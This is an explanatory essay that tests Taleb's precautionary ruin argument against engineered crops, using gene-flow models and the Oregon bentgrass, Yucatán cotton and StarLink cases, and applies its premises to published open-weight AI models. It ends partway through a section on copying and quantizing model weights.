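# Open-weight model derivatives compared with gene flow from engineered crops

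## The ruin argument against engineered crops

In 2014, the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argued that governments should severely limit genetically engineered crops. Engineered genes, they held, spread through a connected world beyond anyone's control, so a mistake could reach the whole system before people understood it, and nobody could reverse it. Their case did not rest on observed harm. Some AI developers now publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy, alter and pass on, and the developers cannot recall the copies. If uncontrolled spread makes engineered crops a ruinous risk, does it make published model weights one too?

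The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine what it does. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone may download, run and change it. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. People make derivatives by fine-tuning (further training on new data), adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged), quantizing (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) or merging the weights of several models into one.

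In plants, gene flow is the movement of genes from one population to another, mostly by pollen and seed. A transgene is a gene that an engineer has inserted. Gene flow has occurred even if a transgene crosses into a wild population and disappears after a season or two, but biologists use the term introgression only when repeated crossing makes the gene a lasting part of the population.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

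*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) takes its central idea from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler can recover from losing half a fortune but must stop playing after losing all of it. Ruin, in this sense, is a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover, such as extinction in biology. The paper describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave.

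They give two reasons why ruin needs its own rules. One is that they measure harm by adding up destruction over time, and ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while the possible gains are finite. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies gains and losses by their probabilities and compares them, but here the comparison is pointless because the loss is always larger.

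The other reason is repetition. Someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin, survives, and on that ground takes it again will eventually go bust. The authors mention a risk of one in ten thousand and state the result in words; the arithmetic is short. If each exposure carries a probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of surviving one is $1-p$, the chance of surviving $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of ruin somewhere along the way is

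$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 1/10,000, this is below 10% after 1,000 exposures, about 63% after 10,000, and above 99% after 50,000.

Multiplying the survival chances like this assumes that the exposures are independent and that $p$ stays constant, and either assumption may not hold. If the danger lies in one hidden fact about a technology, so that either every use is fatal or none is, the total risk stays at one in ten thousand even after ten thousand uses. If people learn, and each exposure carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches two in ten thousand. So the claim that "small risks of ruin always add up" is true only of a particular kind of series, and anyone who applies it to a technology has to show that the technology produces one.

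The formula also doesn't define what counts as an exposure, which matters when a release is irreversible. A gambler can stop after three bets, but someone who releases something that persists and reproduces may have chosen a very large $n$ with a single decision, because the exposure continues whether or not anybody still wants it.

### Local and systemic harm

Local harm, however severe, stays bounded in place and scale, while systemic harm can spread through connections until it affects the whole system. Taleb illustrated the difference in a 2023 interview, Tim Ferriss's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*. If somebody drowns in a swimming pool, their neighbour's odds of drowning don't change, but if somebody dies of COVID, their neighbour's odds of dying of it go up.

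An analyst can apply this test without knowing what the harm would be, by looking only at how the parts of the system connect. When Trevor Charles, a biologist who reviewed the 2014 paper, asked for an example, *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) pointed to finance, power grids and epidemics. A bankruptcy leaves debts that cause further bankruptcies, a surge overloads one relay station and then the next, and an infected person infects others. In each case, harm moves through connected parts until it meets a boundary. None of these examples involves crops. For ecosystems, the response infers that a cascade without boundaries is possible because species depend on each other in networks and people now link ecologies that used to be far apart. This establishes a path for harm but not how much damage would travel along it, which the response holds nobody can know in advance.

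They add a distinction about rare events. In a thin-tailed domain no single case can dominate the total, as no human being weighs more than ten average adults. In a fat-tailed domain one case can, as a single person can own more than the poorest two billion together. The formal boundary they use is the class of subexponential distributions. Take $n$ independent draws, call their sum $S_n$ and the largest of them $M_n$; for these distributions

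$$\frac{P(S_n>x)}{P(M_n>x)}\to 1 \quad\text{as } x\to\infty.$$

When draws from a fat-tailed distribution add up to an enormous total, it is because one draw was enormous. Taleb and colleagues trace fat tails in human affairs to interdependence, because coupled shocks reinforce each other instead of largely averaging out as independent shocks do. Their example is the financial crash of 2008, which followed a period when the data were so calm that it was called "the great moderation".

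Put together, the two distinctions give four quadrants, and strict precaution applies in only one of them.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

The paper contrasts engineered crops with nuclear energy. It treats nuclear accidents as local when the amounts involved are small, and therefore suited to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

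Taleb and colleagues shift the burden of proof when a risk is both fat-tailed and systemic. In most policy disputes, whoever wants a restriction has to show harm. Under their rule, whoever proposes the action has to show the absence of harm, to near scientific certainty. This goes well beyond the Rio Declaration, the United Nations text they quote for comparison, which says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures". Rio's wording keeps cost as a consideration, which Taleb and colleagues leave out.

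Under the ruin argument, uncertainty about engineered crops also counts against whoever proposes them. Taleb gave Ferriss the example of a passenger who hears at the gate that the airline is unsure of the pilot's skills. The passenger does not need proof that the pilot is bad to refuse to board. In a thin-tailed domain, more uncertainty hardly matters, since it might raise the probability of ruin from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$, and both are negligible. In a fat-tailed domain, the probability starts much higher, and doubts about the model raise it further. Waiting for evidence does not help, because evidence of ruin arrives together with the ruin.

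### What the crop case assumes

The argument so far is not specific to plants. Applying the rule to engineered crops requires further premises about the crops themselves. These premises can be assessed separately, and a different technology might satisfy only some of them.

Taleb and colleagues first argue that engineered crops have "the propensity to spread uncontrollably". When Charles asked for a citation, they named a 2013 atlas of transgene escapes by Bauer-Panskus and colleagues and added that their main concern was the connectivity of the system. Their second premise is that introgression makes the spread irreversible, because once wild plants have crossed with engineered ones, nobody can separate the two again. Their third is that the effects are unknown. They say that nobody tests the ecological consequences in the wild before release, or the foods on people before they reach the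 market.

The argument also depends on how the change comes about. Breeders select among small variations over many generations, and a harmful variety tends to die out where it arose. Engineers take a gene from a distant species, a fish gene for a tomato in the paper's example, and the altered plant can become a large share of its species almost at once. The paper calls this top-down engineering. Its objection is to skipping the slow trial over generations, not to human involvement, since breeding is a human activity too.

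Critics had their strongest factual objection to this premise. Charles asked which techniques the label "GMO" covers and why. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues replied that they meant targeted changes to genetic structure, and they cited a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranks techniques by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four techniques at the risky end are forms of genetic engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, in which breeders mutate genes with chemicals or radiation and then select among the results, and the group's definition leaves it out. They answered that the ranking concerned genetic surprises and that ecological ones might rank differently. A critic in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015) goes further and denies that "GMO" is a meaningful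 category at all. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues have since narrowed the target to transgenics, meaning gene transfers, and call the broader label deceitful. The definition matters because a precautionary rule has to apply to some class of things, and if that class is badly drawn, the rule will stop harmless cases and let dangerous ones through.

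The argument's last points concern monoculture and the shared food supply. In a monoculture, many users rely on one variety, so one flaw affects all of them. The paper's example is the potato famine of the nineteenth century. In 2014, engineered varieties made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans, and people eat corn as syrup, starch and meal as well as on the cob.

The ruin argument depends only partly on gene flow. If an engineered maize shed no viable pollen and set no fertile seed, the premises about spread and entanglement would no longer apply, but those about monoculture and food would. Nearly every grower in a country could still plant it, its syrup would still be in half the products in the supermarket, and a flaw that the tests had missed would still reach almost everyone.

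Critics and defenders have both blurred this point. Charles said the paper conflated monoculture with genetic engineering. Its authors replied that they had listed the two as distinct contributions to the risk and thought monoculture worrying in ordinary crops too. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, retells the argument as one chain in which genes escape into other crops and make them so desirable that the world plants nothing else, and then a new disease wipes out the food supply. That version depends entirely on gene flow, which makes it easy for the lab to object that biology does not work that way. The original argument is harder to refute because its routes to harm are parallel.

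The routes differ in permanence. Farmers who regret a monoculture can sow something else, given time and seed, but nobody can remove engineered genes that have spread through a wild population. The argument for ruin in the strict sense needs both the scale of monoculture and the permanence of introgression, unless the damage is complete before anybody notices it.

Taleb has since based his argument mainly on spread. "Uncontrolled spread is fat-tailed", he told Ferriss, explaining that he favoured vaccines, whose risk is thin-tailed, and opposed engineered crops "because they spread in the environment". Billions of people took the COVID vaccines, so if wide exposure alone made a risk systemic, vaccines would fail the test just as corn syrup would. Taleb defended them partly by arguing that COVID was the larger danger. He also argued that after a billion closely watched doses, the early cases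 of any delayed genetic harm would have shown up. A defender of engineered maize could try the same argument, though Taleb's complaint is that nobody has studied the maize nearly as carefully. Shared exposure is different from harm that spreads, and only the latter matches the swimming-pool test.

Taleb and colleagues' point about recalls also depends on permanence. They list drugs that manufacturers withdrew after the damage came to light, including thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, and note that most such risks were local. They reserve the strong form of precaution for risks that are not local, since "systemic risks would result in a recall happening too late". A recall can be too late because the harm has already spread by the time anyone notices, or because the product can't be retrieved even if somebody notices on the first day. Pills do not reproduce, so a drug recall faces only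 the first problem, while recalling an introgressed gene involves both.

### Objections to the form of the argument

Much of the published criticism concerns plant biology and would not apply to another technology, but some concerns the reasoning itself and matters wherever anyone tries to reuse the argument.

The most obvious objection to the ruin argument is that it treats the loss as infinite. If a loss is infinite, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts as much as a one-in-ten chance, and no benefit can outweigh either. Prompted by debates about AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes a graded rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One way to write this down is to let $B$ be the benefit of an action, $L$ the loss if it fails, and $p$ the probability of failure. The action is then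 acceptable only if $pL < B$, or equivalently $p < B/L$. As $L$ grows, the tolerable probability shrinks towards zero, but it reaches zero only if $L$ is infinite, as the ruin argument assumes.

The defence of treating ruin as an infinite loss is that total destruction is different in kind. Losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because it also removes every future that would have followed. That seems right, but it shows only that the loss is far worse than proportional, not that it is infinite. A very large finite loss would justify most of the same caution and would let us ignore absurdly small probabilities. Brian Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* takes roughly this position. He thinks one-sided burdens of proof lead to extreme conclusions and prefers to weigh expected values on both sides, but he still recommends a high degree of caution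 about novel and transformative technologies. Treating the loss as finite therefore weakens the case for caution less than one might expect.

A more serious problem is that the ruin argument extends infinite harm from the destruction of a whole system to the destruction of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system". Many permanent losses fit that description without being close to ruin. For example, a wild grass that permanently carries a transgene has changed irreversibly, but it may still be healthy.

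A related complaint is that any non-zero probability of ruin seems to be enough to trigger the principle, which makes it look like Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere chance of an infinite reward should settle whether to believe in God. A writer in The Stream says the same reasoning would have humanity switch everything off because of a possible alien invasion, which would have enormous consequences but for which there is no evidence. In their 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues deny the resemblance and reject several such cases. The Loch Ness monster, if it exists, can harm only people in Loch Ness. A pedestrian killed on the road does not cause other pedestrians to die. Scratching one's nose might in theory set off a hurricane, but trillions of similar small disturbances have occurred in nature and life is still here. They judge these cases by mechanism, asking whether harm could spread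 from the action to the whole system and whether similar things have already happened in nature over a long period.

That filter is better than the critics allow, but it awkwardly limits how the argument can be challenged. Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs* quotes Ropeik's objection that the case for catastrophe rests largely on speculation and that none of the studies cited for it points to ruin. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the principle does not need evidence of harm. They also give little weight to a clean record, which they compare to surviving a round of Russian roulette. The practical way left to defeat the argument on the facts is to show a boundary that stops the harm from spreading.

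Bans also carry risks, and the ruin argument is weaker on this point. *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016), by an essayist who was due to debate Taleb, calls a ban on biotech crops under the precautionary principle "a great moral wrong". The philosopher Neil Manson argues more formally, according to a student paper on jzhao.xyz, that a rule forbidding whatever might possibly lead to catastrophe defeats itself. Someone can always describe a way in which the ban leads to catastrophe too, such as by blocking the one crop that would have survived a new blight. Since both choices then carry a possible infinite loss, the rule forbids both growing the crops and banning them.

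Taleb and colleagues call the argument that engineered crops are needed to prevent famine a red herring, like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They argue that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that the United States turns more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed two thirds of a billion people. More generally, they argue that removing a source of danger differs from adding a remedy, because remedies have unforeseen side effects. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had charged believers in precaution with a "false belief that nature is benign". Taleb and colleagues reply that nature need only be thoroughly tested, not benign. This is a fair reply for crops, since there are other ways to feed people. As a general principle, it assumes that the world without the new technology is not itself heading for ruin, which has to be argued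 case by case.

### The premises as questions about models

The authors were writing about plants, and what two of them have said since gives little guidance on AI. In the interview with Ferriss, Taleb ranked pandemics first and wars a close second among fat-tailed dangers, and brought up language models as a poor startup investment. Rupert Read, the philosopher among the five, announced a keynote on "the insanity of a world in which AI is largely unregulated", a complaint about AI in general. Neither remark applies the ruin argument to published weights. Anyone who wants to apply it has to put the premises to models one by one:

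1. Do copies and derivatives of a released model multiply without the developer's help or consent, and does anything slow them down?
2. Once people have fine-tuned and merged a model, can anyone still find the descendants that carry a flaw and remove it from them?
3. Do tests before release miss the harms that matter, including those that appear only after strangers have altered the weights?
4. Does a new model become common before experience has had time to weed out its mistakes?
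5. Do so many people rely on one model that a single flaw reaches all of them, and would that be any different if the developer had kept the weights private?
6. If a harm appears in one place, does it make the same harm more likely elsewhere, as an infection does, or do separate local harms simply add up?
7. Could a recall work if somebody discovered the flaw on the first day?
8. Is there a path from the release to a loss from which the whole system could not recover, or is the release merely impossible to undo?

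## How engineered genes spread among plants and what followed

Farmers have grown engineered crops for 30 years, much longer than open-weight AI models have been in use. Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks (2026), in *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties*, put the area at more than 218 million hectares in 2024. For much of that time, biologists, farmers and food testers have been finding the inserted genes where nobody meant them to be. It is harder to establish whether the genes did any damage there.

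### From the field to a wild population

A transgene leaves a field in pollen or seed. Pollen has to reach a compatible plant in flower before the pollen dies, and in some grasses it lives only a few hours. Seed can germinate without reaching another plant, either where it lands or in a later year after lying in the soil.

When crop pollen fertilizes a wild relative, the seed grows into a hybrid with half its genes from the crop. Many lineages end there because the hybrid is sterile or too weak to compete. *Fitness and Ecological Risk of Hybrid Progenies of Wild and Herbicide-Tolerant Soybeans* reports that first-generation hybrids, bred by hand, were less fit than their parents. The next generation recovered and grew heavier than wild soybeans, but plants that carried the transgene did no better than siblings without it. A hybrid's gains and losses can therefore come from mixing two whole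 genomes rather than from the inserted gene.

A fertile hybrid growing among wild plants will mostly mate with them. Each of these backcrosses halves the crop's share of the genome, which falls below 1% after six of them. The transgene isn't diluted this way, because a plant either has it or lacks it, and a parent with one copy passes it to half its offspring. Eventually the population contains plants that are wild in nearly every respect but carry the engineered gene and whatever crop genes sit close to it on the chromosome. Biologists say the gene has introgressed if it persists in the population.

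*Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* (Ridley and Alexander, 2016) reports that 22 of the world's 25 most important crops exchange genes with free-living relatives. But maize, wheat, potatoes and tomatoes rarely hybridize outside the regions where they originated, while sugar beet, carrots and ryegrass do so readily.

### Arrival against selection

Population geneticists have a simple model for what happens next. Let $q$ be the frequency of the transgene in the wild population, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene. Suppose it costs its carriers a fraction $s$ of their offspring, and that in each generation crop genes replace a fraction $m$ of the local ones. In the simplest version each plant carries one copy. Selection acts first, then the new genes arrive, and the frequency in the next generation is

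$$q' = (1-m)\,\frac{q(1-s)}{1-sq} + m.$$

Apart from the trivial case in which every plant already has the gene, the frequency stops changing at

$$q = \frac{m}{s} \quad\text{if } m<s.$$

Arriving genes raise the frequency $q$ by about $m(1-q)$ per generation, since an arriving gene changes the frequency only if it replaces a wild copy. Selection lowers $q$ by about $sq(1-q)$. The two effects cancel when $q = m/s$. Real plants carry two or more copies of each gene, so for them $m/s$ is an approximation, which works well when $m$ is much smaller than $s$.

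If crop pollen fertilizes 2% of the wild seeds, $m$ = 0.01, because pollen supplies half of a seed's genes. If plants carrying the transgene produce 10% fewer offspring, $s$ = 0.1 and the transgene's frequency settles at 10%. If farmers then stop growing the crop, the frequency falls below 1% after about 23 generations.

If the gene lowers a plant's fitness by only 2%, the same small inflow of pollen keeps it at a frequency of 50%. If the reduction is below 1%, there is no balance, and the transgene replaces the wild version even though it slightly harms every plant that carries it. In *Consequences of recurrent gene flow from crops to wild relatives*, Haygood, Ives and Andow (2003) modelled this outcome, which they call genetic assimilation, in a wild population that keeps receiving crop pollen. They also modelled demographic swamping, in which the hybrids are less fertile than their wild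 parents and the whole population shrinks. Natural selection therefore removes harmful genes only when they arrive slowly compared with the harm they do.

A gene that neither helps nor harms the plant becomes more common for as long as it keeps arriving. At a migration rate of $m$ = 0.01 per generation, its frequency reaches 63% after 100 generations, and it stays at roughly the same level once the arrivals stop. *New Genes in Traditional Seed Systems*, a simulation of maize in farming villages, reports the same steady increase for a neutral transgene and a faster increase for one with a selective advantage of up to 5%. The advantageous gene spread faster still when farmers replaced their seed with other people's.

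Once an advantageous gene has entered a wild population, it can spread without more pollen from the crop. If carriers leave 10% more offspring than other plants and a single season of pollen brings the gene to 1% of the population, it will reach half the population in about 48 generations and 99% in about 96. The advantage can be much larger. *Simulating evolutionary responses of an introgressed insect resistance trait* (Meier, Trtikova and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which wild sunflowers with a Bt gene, a bacterial gene whose protein kills certain insects, made up to 55% more seeds than plants without it. If carriers also left 55% more offspring, the gene would go from 1% to half the population in 11 generations.

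The model treats $s$ as fixed, but its size and even its sign depend on where the plant grows. *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* describes how resistance is an enormous advantage on sprayed land and can be a handicap on unsprayed land nearby, so resistant and susceptible plants both persist where the two kinds of land are mixed.

### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

The best-documented escape involved creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses. Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto engineered it to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so that groundskeepers could spray a green and kill everything else growing there. Creeping bentgrass was especially likely to escape because it is a perennial that pollinates by wind and mates mostly with other plants rather than itself. It also has tiny seeds and can spread by creeping stems that take root. Only about 1% of its pollen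 is still alive two hours after release, but a field releases a great deal of pollen.

In 2002 growers planted 162 hectares of the grass for seed near Madras, Oregon, inside a 4,500-hectare control area that the state had set up. The grass was still regulated. In August 2003 windstorms carried ripe seed heads out of the fields. (Some press reports wrongly give the year as 2013.) According to High Country News, a magazine covering the American West, pollen from the fields fertilized ordinary bentgrass up to 13 miles (21 km) away. Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose* instead gives 13 miles as the distance the storms blew seed. The difference matters because seed, unlike pollen, can start a new population on bare ground.

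Scotts removed the fields after the 2003 harvest and sent crews to kill the plants that had escaped. After that, the crop supplied no more engineered genes, so what happened next depended on the plants already growing outside the fields.

Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass*, tracked the gene from 2003 to 2006 along 610 km of canals, ditches, roadsides and pipelines. They collected seed from plants growing wild, raised the seedlings in a greenhouse, sprayed them twice with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the gene. In the species and years where they found such transfer, 0.004% to 2.8% of the seedlings from plants without the gene had acquired it through pollen. In creeping bentgrass the share fell from nearly 3% in 2003 to zero in 2006, but they sampled different areas each year and warn against comparing the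 years directly. Across all species and years, 146 of about 372,000 seedlings carried the gene.

In 2006, 62% of the creeping bentgrass plants tested in the survey were transgenic, although the preceding numbers would lead one to expect the gene to be fading away. Pollen could not have produced that result, and Zapiola and Mallory-Smith attribute it mainly to seed. Between 90% and 99% of the seedlings from escaped transgenic plants carried the gene, and each of those plants could live and set seed for years. Farmers and irrigation workers were also spraying glyphosate on the ditches where the grass grew. In the model's terms, the gene gave plants a large advantage there and was neutral where nobody sprayed. A risk assessor who had measured only pollen flow would have greatly underestimated the gene's spread.

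The gene also crossed into other species. In the survey, researchers confirmed 82 transgenic hybrid seedlings from redtop, a related grass, and one from a cross with rabbitfoot grass, which belongs to a different genus. They grew these seedlings in a greenhouse from seed collected in the wild. The only hybrid they confirmed as an established plant outdoors had no transgene. Several established transgenic plants looked like hybrids, but genetic markers could not show whether they were. A crew looking for bentgrass may miss plants that look intermediate between species, whether or not they are hybrids.

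A second population turned up in 2010 in Malheur County, on the other side of the state. The grass had crossed the Snake River from seed fields in Idaho. Landowners noticed that Roundup no longer worked on the bentgrass in their ditches. Roundup was the only herbicide approved for use near water, so crews had to wait until the ditches ran dry in spring and autumn to spray something else. By early 2017, after Scotts had spent millions on eradication, the grass was scattered over about 20 square miles of Malheur County and a similar area around Madras, according to Newsweek.

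The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, the most the law allowed. In 2015 it agreed to release the company from responsibility for the grass if Scotts did three more years of control work, advised landowners until 2023 and promised not to sell the grass. In their petition for deregulation, Scotts and Monsanto said they would never market or propagate the plant, and described the escaped plants as "successfully managed for ten years". The department deregulated the grass in January 2017. Under its rules, the department could refuse only if the grass was a plant pest, and being a weed did not make it one. By the time of the deregulation, Malheur County had listed the grass as a noxious weed, which requires landowners to remove it themselves.

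The outlook improved that spring, when regulators approved another herbicide for summer use on the grass. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* reported that Scotts found only 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 around Madras in one season's spraying. But Zapiola and Mallory-Smith had found transgenic plants near Madras on every yearly visit from 2008 to 2016. In 2018, High Country News reported feral plants in all three affected counties and found nobody who believed full eradication was possible. It put the cost of control at $250,000 a year and reported that the grass had caused no catastrophe or lost exports. The grass clogs ditches and collects sediment, and local farmers expect to fight it for the rest of their lives.

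### Wild cotton in Yucatán

Bentgrass shows how a transgene persists, but the Oregon survey did not measure the gene's effects on other species. Vázquez-Barrios, Boege and colleagues (2021) tried to measure such effects in wild cotton in Mexico, where the plant originated. For *Ongoing ecological and evolutionary consequences by the presence of transgenes*, they sampled 61 plants in a two-hectare patch of coastal dune inside a Yucatán nature reserve. Monitoring in 2008 had found no transgenes in the region's wild cotton, but in 2018, 37 of the 61 plants had at least one. The genes may have spread very fast, but a few transgenic seeds founding a small patch would give a similar figure even if the genes gave the plants no advantage. The researchers do not know how the genes got there.

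Cotton leaves produce nectar that attracts ants, which drive off leaf-eating insects. A damaged plant normally makes more nectar. To test whether transgenes alter this defence, the researchers compared seven plants without a transgene, seven with a Bt gene and seven with the glyphosate-resistance gene. On each plant, they sprayed some leaves with water and others with methyl jasmonate, a hormone that sets off the damage response. They measured the nectar, let ants in and counted them over two days, and photographed leaves to see how much insects had eaten.

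Ordinary wild plants made more nectar after the hormone, as expected. The Bt plants made a lot of nectar with or without it, and the glyphosate-resistant plants made very little either way. *Camponotus planatus*, an aggressive ant that defends the plant well, made up 23 of the 33 ants on the Bt plants and 22 of the 42 on ordinary ones, but only 6 of the 34 on glyphosate-resistant plants. The most common ant on the glyphosate-resistant plants was a docile species that defends plants poorly. Those plants also lost the most leaf to insects.

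They lost only about 4.4% of their leaf area, and wild cotton tolerates losses approaching half. Damage to the Bt plants did not differ significantly from damage to ordinary ones. Of the 18 ants of an invasive species that were found, 14 were on plants without transgenes, which makes it hard to describe the changes as simply good or bad for the dune.

The evidence is thin because each group had only seven plants, all from one patch, and the key nectar result for ordinary plants only just reached statistical significance ($P$ = 0.048). Vázquez-Barrios and colleagues call it a first line of evidence that needs larger samples. The study also can't separate the transgene's effects on nectar from those of other cultivated genes that a wild plant may have inherited from the same cultivated ancestor. The soybean crosses show that this is a real possibility. The study's more lasting contribution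 is probably its list of things to measure, since a field trial that recorded only yield and pest damage would have missed the nectar and the ants.

### StarLink maize

Withdrawal sometimes works, as it did with StarLink, a maize variety with a Bt protein called Cry9C. The protein breaks down slowly in digestive fluids, as some food allergens do, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not rule out that it would cause allergies. In 1998 the agency therefore approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use, on condition that growers kept it out of human food. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) gives the area planted as 9,018 acres in 1998 and 350,000 in 2000, still less than half a percent of American maize.

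In September 2000 testers found traces of StarLink maize in taco shells that Kraft made and sold under the Taco Bell name. A second recall, of shells from Safeway stores, followed on 11 October, according to *The StarLink Situation* by Harl, Ginder and colleagues. Companies eventually recalled hundreds of products. A University of Hawaii bulletin says that up to half of the 2000 harvest may have been affected, and that it is unclear how such a small planting could have reached so much of it. The grain trade had no system for keeping varieties apart, and growers, shippers and processors following standard practice had mixed StarLink with food maize.

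Aventis, the company behind StarLink, gave up the variety's registration, recalled harvests that contained it and worked with regulators to divert contaminated grain to animal feed and industrial use. Mills and grain handlers ran more than four million tests. EPA estimated an upper bound of 57 micrograms of Cry9C eaten per person per day in 2000. Its high-end estimate for 2006 was 0.007 micrograms, about 8,000 times less. EPA (2007) reported that 99.99% of more than 412 million bushels tested negative in 2006. Taken at face value, that means tens of thousands of bushels still contained traces of a variety that nobody had been allowed to sell for six years. In April 2008, the Food and Drug Administration issued a notice ending its advice to test for the protein.

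StarLink was easier to remove because it was maize. American farmers mostly buy fresh maize seed every year, so almost nobody sowed StarLink once the company stopped selling it, and the Midwest has no wild maize in which the gene could persist. Removing an engineered gene from bentgrass would have been harder because the plant is perennial, its buried seed can sprout later, and it has wild relatives that can carry the gene.

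The recall still came too late to prevent exposure, because people had eaten StarLink before anyone tested a taco shell. EPA found no reliable evidence that it made anyone ill. If Cry9C had been a potent allergen, though, the restriction to animal feed would not have protected people, and the later clean-up could not have undone the harm.

### What harm the escapes have done

Ridley and Alexander, who work at EPA, write that gene flow could have two serious outcomes for wild plants: it could drive a crop's wild relative to extinction or turn one into an invasive weed. They call both outcomes "rarely observed". Crop genes have persisted in wild relatives in more than a dozen documented cases, most of them without genetic engineering. In at least one damaging case, conventional sugar beet crossed with wild sea beet, and the hybrids became a persistent weed that significantly reduced European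 sugar yields. An engineered gene could in principle spread the same way, but gene flow can do harm without genetic engineering.

The clearest harm from engineered genes so far is commercial. In 2013 a farmer in eastern Oregon found glyphosate-resistant wheat in a field, a variety that Monsanto had tested and then abandoned. Japan and South Korea temporarily stopped buying wheat from the Pacific Northwest. The harm spread, in a sense, from one field to a whole region's exports, but it spread through the buyers' rules and ended when they resumed buying.

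This record is usually taken to show that the presence of a transgene in wild plants is not harm in itself. Guidance from the European Food Safety Authority, summarized by Grantina-Ievina and Rostoks, treats gene flow as a possible pathway to harm rather than a hazard. On this view, a transgene matters ecologically only if it gives its carriers an advantage, and wild plants may reduce the effect of even that advantage. Most wild relatives of crops are still recognizably wild after thousands of years of growing near them. In *Compensation of Wild Plants Weakens the Effects of Crop-Wild Gene Flow*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied wild rice and insect-resistant engineered rice and concluded that the wild plants' capacity to compensate reduced the effect of the crop's genes.

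The problem with this reading is that there has been little research. When Meier and colleagues searched for studies of how an insect-resistance transgene affects a wild plant and the animals around it, they found two, at a time when farmers were growing engineered crops on 160 million hectares. Both found large advantages for the plants. One was the sunflower study. In the other, rice hybrids suffered up to 79% less insect damage and were up to 47% more fertile than controls when pests were abundant. Meier's group could not plant transgenic wild radish in Switzerland, so they imitated the gene's effect by spraying wild radish with insecticide every week. In one experiment, sprayed plants produced about 200 seeds each and unsprayed ones about 95. The experiment used only 20 plants, and insecticide is a crude substitute for a gene, but a gene can spread after the crop has gone with a far smaller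 advantage than doubled seed production.

A clean record also shows less when it covers few cases. Suppose biologists had followed a dozen independent introgressions and seen no serious harm in any of them. If the true chance of serious harm were one in five each time, that result would still occur about 7% of the time. "Serious" here means losing a wild plant from a region, which is far less severe than ruin. Even a thousand cases can't rule out an event that would happen only once.

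Taleb and colleagues would say that this settles the matter in favour of precaution. But the cases also provide evidence of boundaries, which counts against precaution even under their argument. A transgene can spread only where its carriers can mate and grow. The bentgrass gene has moved into close relatives and along wet ditches, it has no advantage where nobody sprays glyphosate, and after two decades it is a nuisance in three counties. Its spread there is probably irreversible, but the harm has stayed local. To become systemic, the harm would have to travel further than the gene does, through the food web. The cotton study examined the first few links of such a chain, from gene to nectar to ants to leaves, and by the last link the effect was a few percent of leaf area. This is weak evidence that the disturbance fades as it moves along the chain.

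These boundaries belong to particular genes, and a different gene could have wider ones. Carol Mallory-Smith, who co-wrote the bentgrass study, told High Country News that glyphosate resistance is a fairly benign trait in the wild and that she worries more about weedy plants with engineered tolerance to drought, salt or heat. Bergeson (2026) reports in *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* that in August 2026 the Department of Agriculture deregulated a chestnut tree that tolerates the fungus that destroyed its species' forests. Unlike glyphosate resistance, this gene helps its carrier without any spraying, and the tree's backers hope it will spread. If it does and the gene proves faulty, ending the planting will not remove it, but the tree takes years to flower, so people will have decades to notice the fault.

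## How a released model multiplies

A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the files or compute new weights from them without the developer's help or knowledge. Much of this happens in public on Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share models. The site held more than 3 million models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

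### What each method does to the weights

An exact copy of a model has the same weights as the original, so it behaves identically, and quality doesn't decline however many copies are made. Plants that reproduce by crossing can't copy themselves exactly, and after repeated backcrossing, little of the crop's genome remains except the transgene.

Quantization produces a smaller and slightly inaccurate copy. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which can take about 65,000 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. In the simplest scheme, software picks a step size $s$ for a block of weights and moves each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of it:

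$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

With a step size of $s$ = 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. As long as the 16 values span the whole block, no weight moves by more than half a step. A model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, far more than a home graphics card has. At 4 bits it needs about 15 gigabytes, plus a little for the step sizes. Simple quantization requires no training, only a program that does the rounding.

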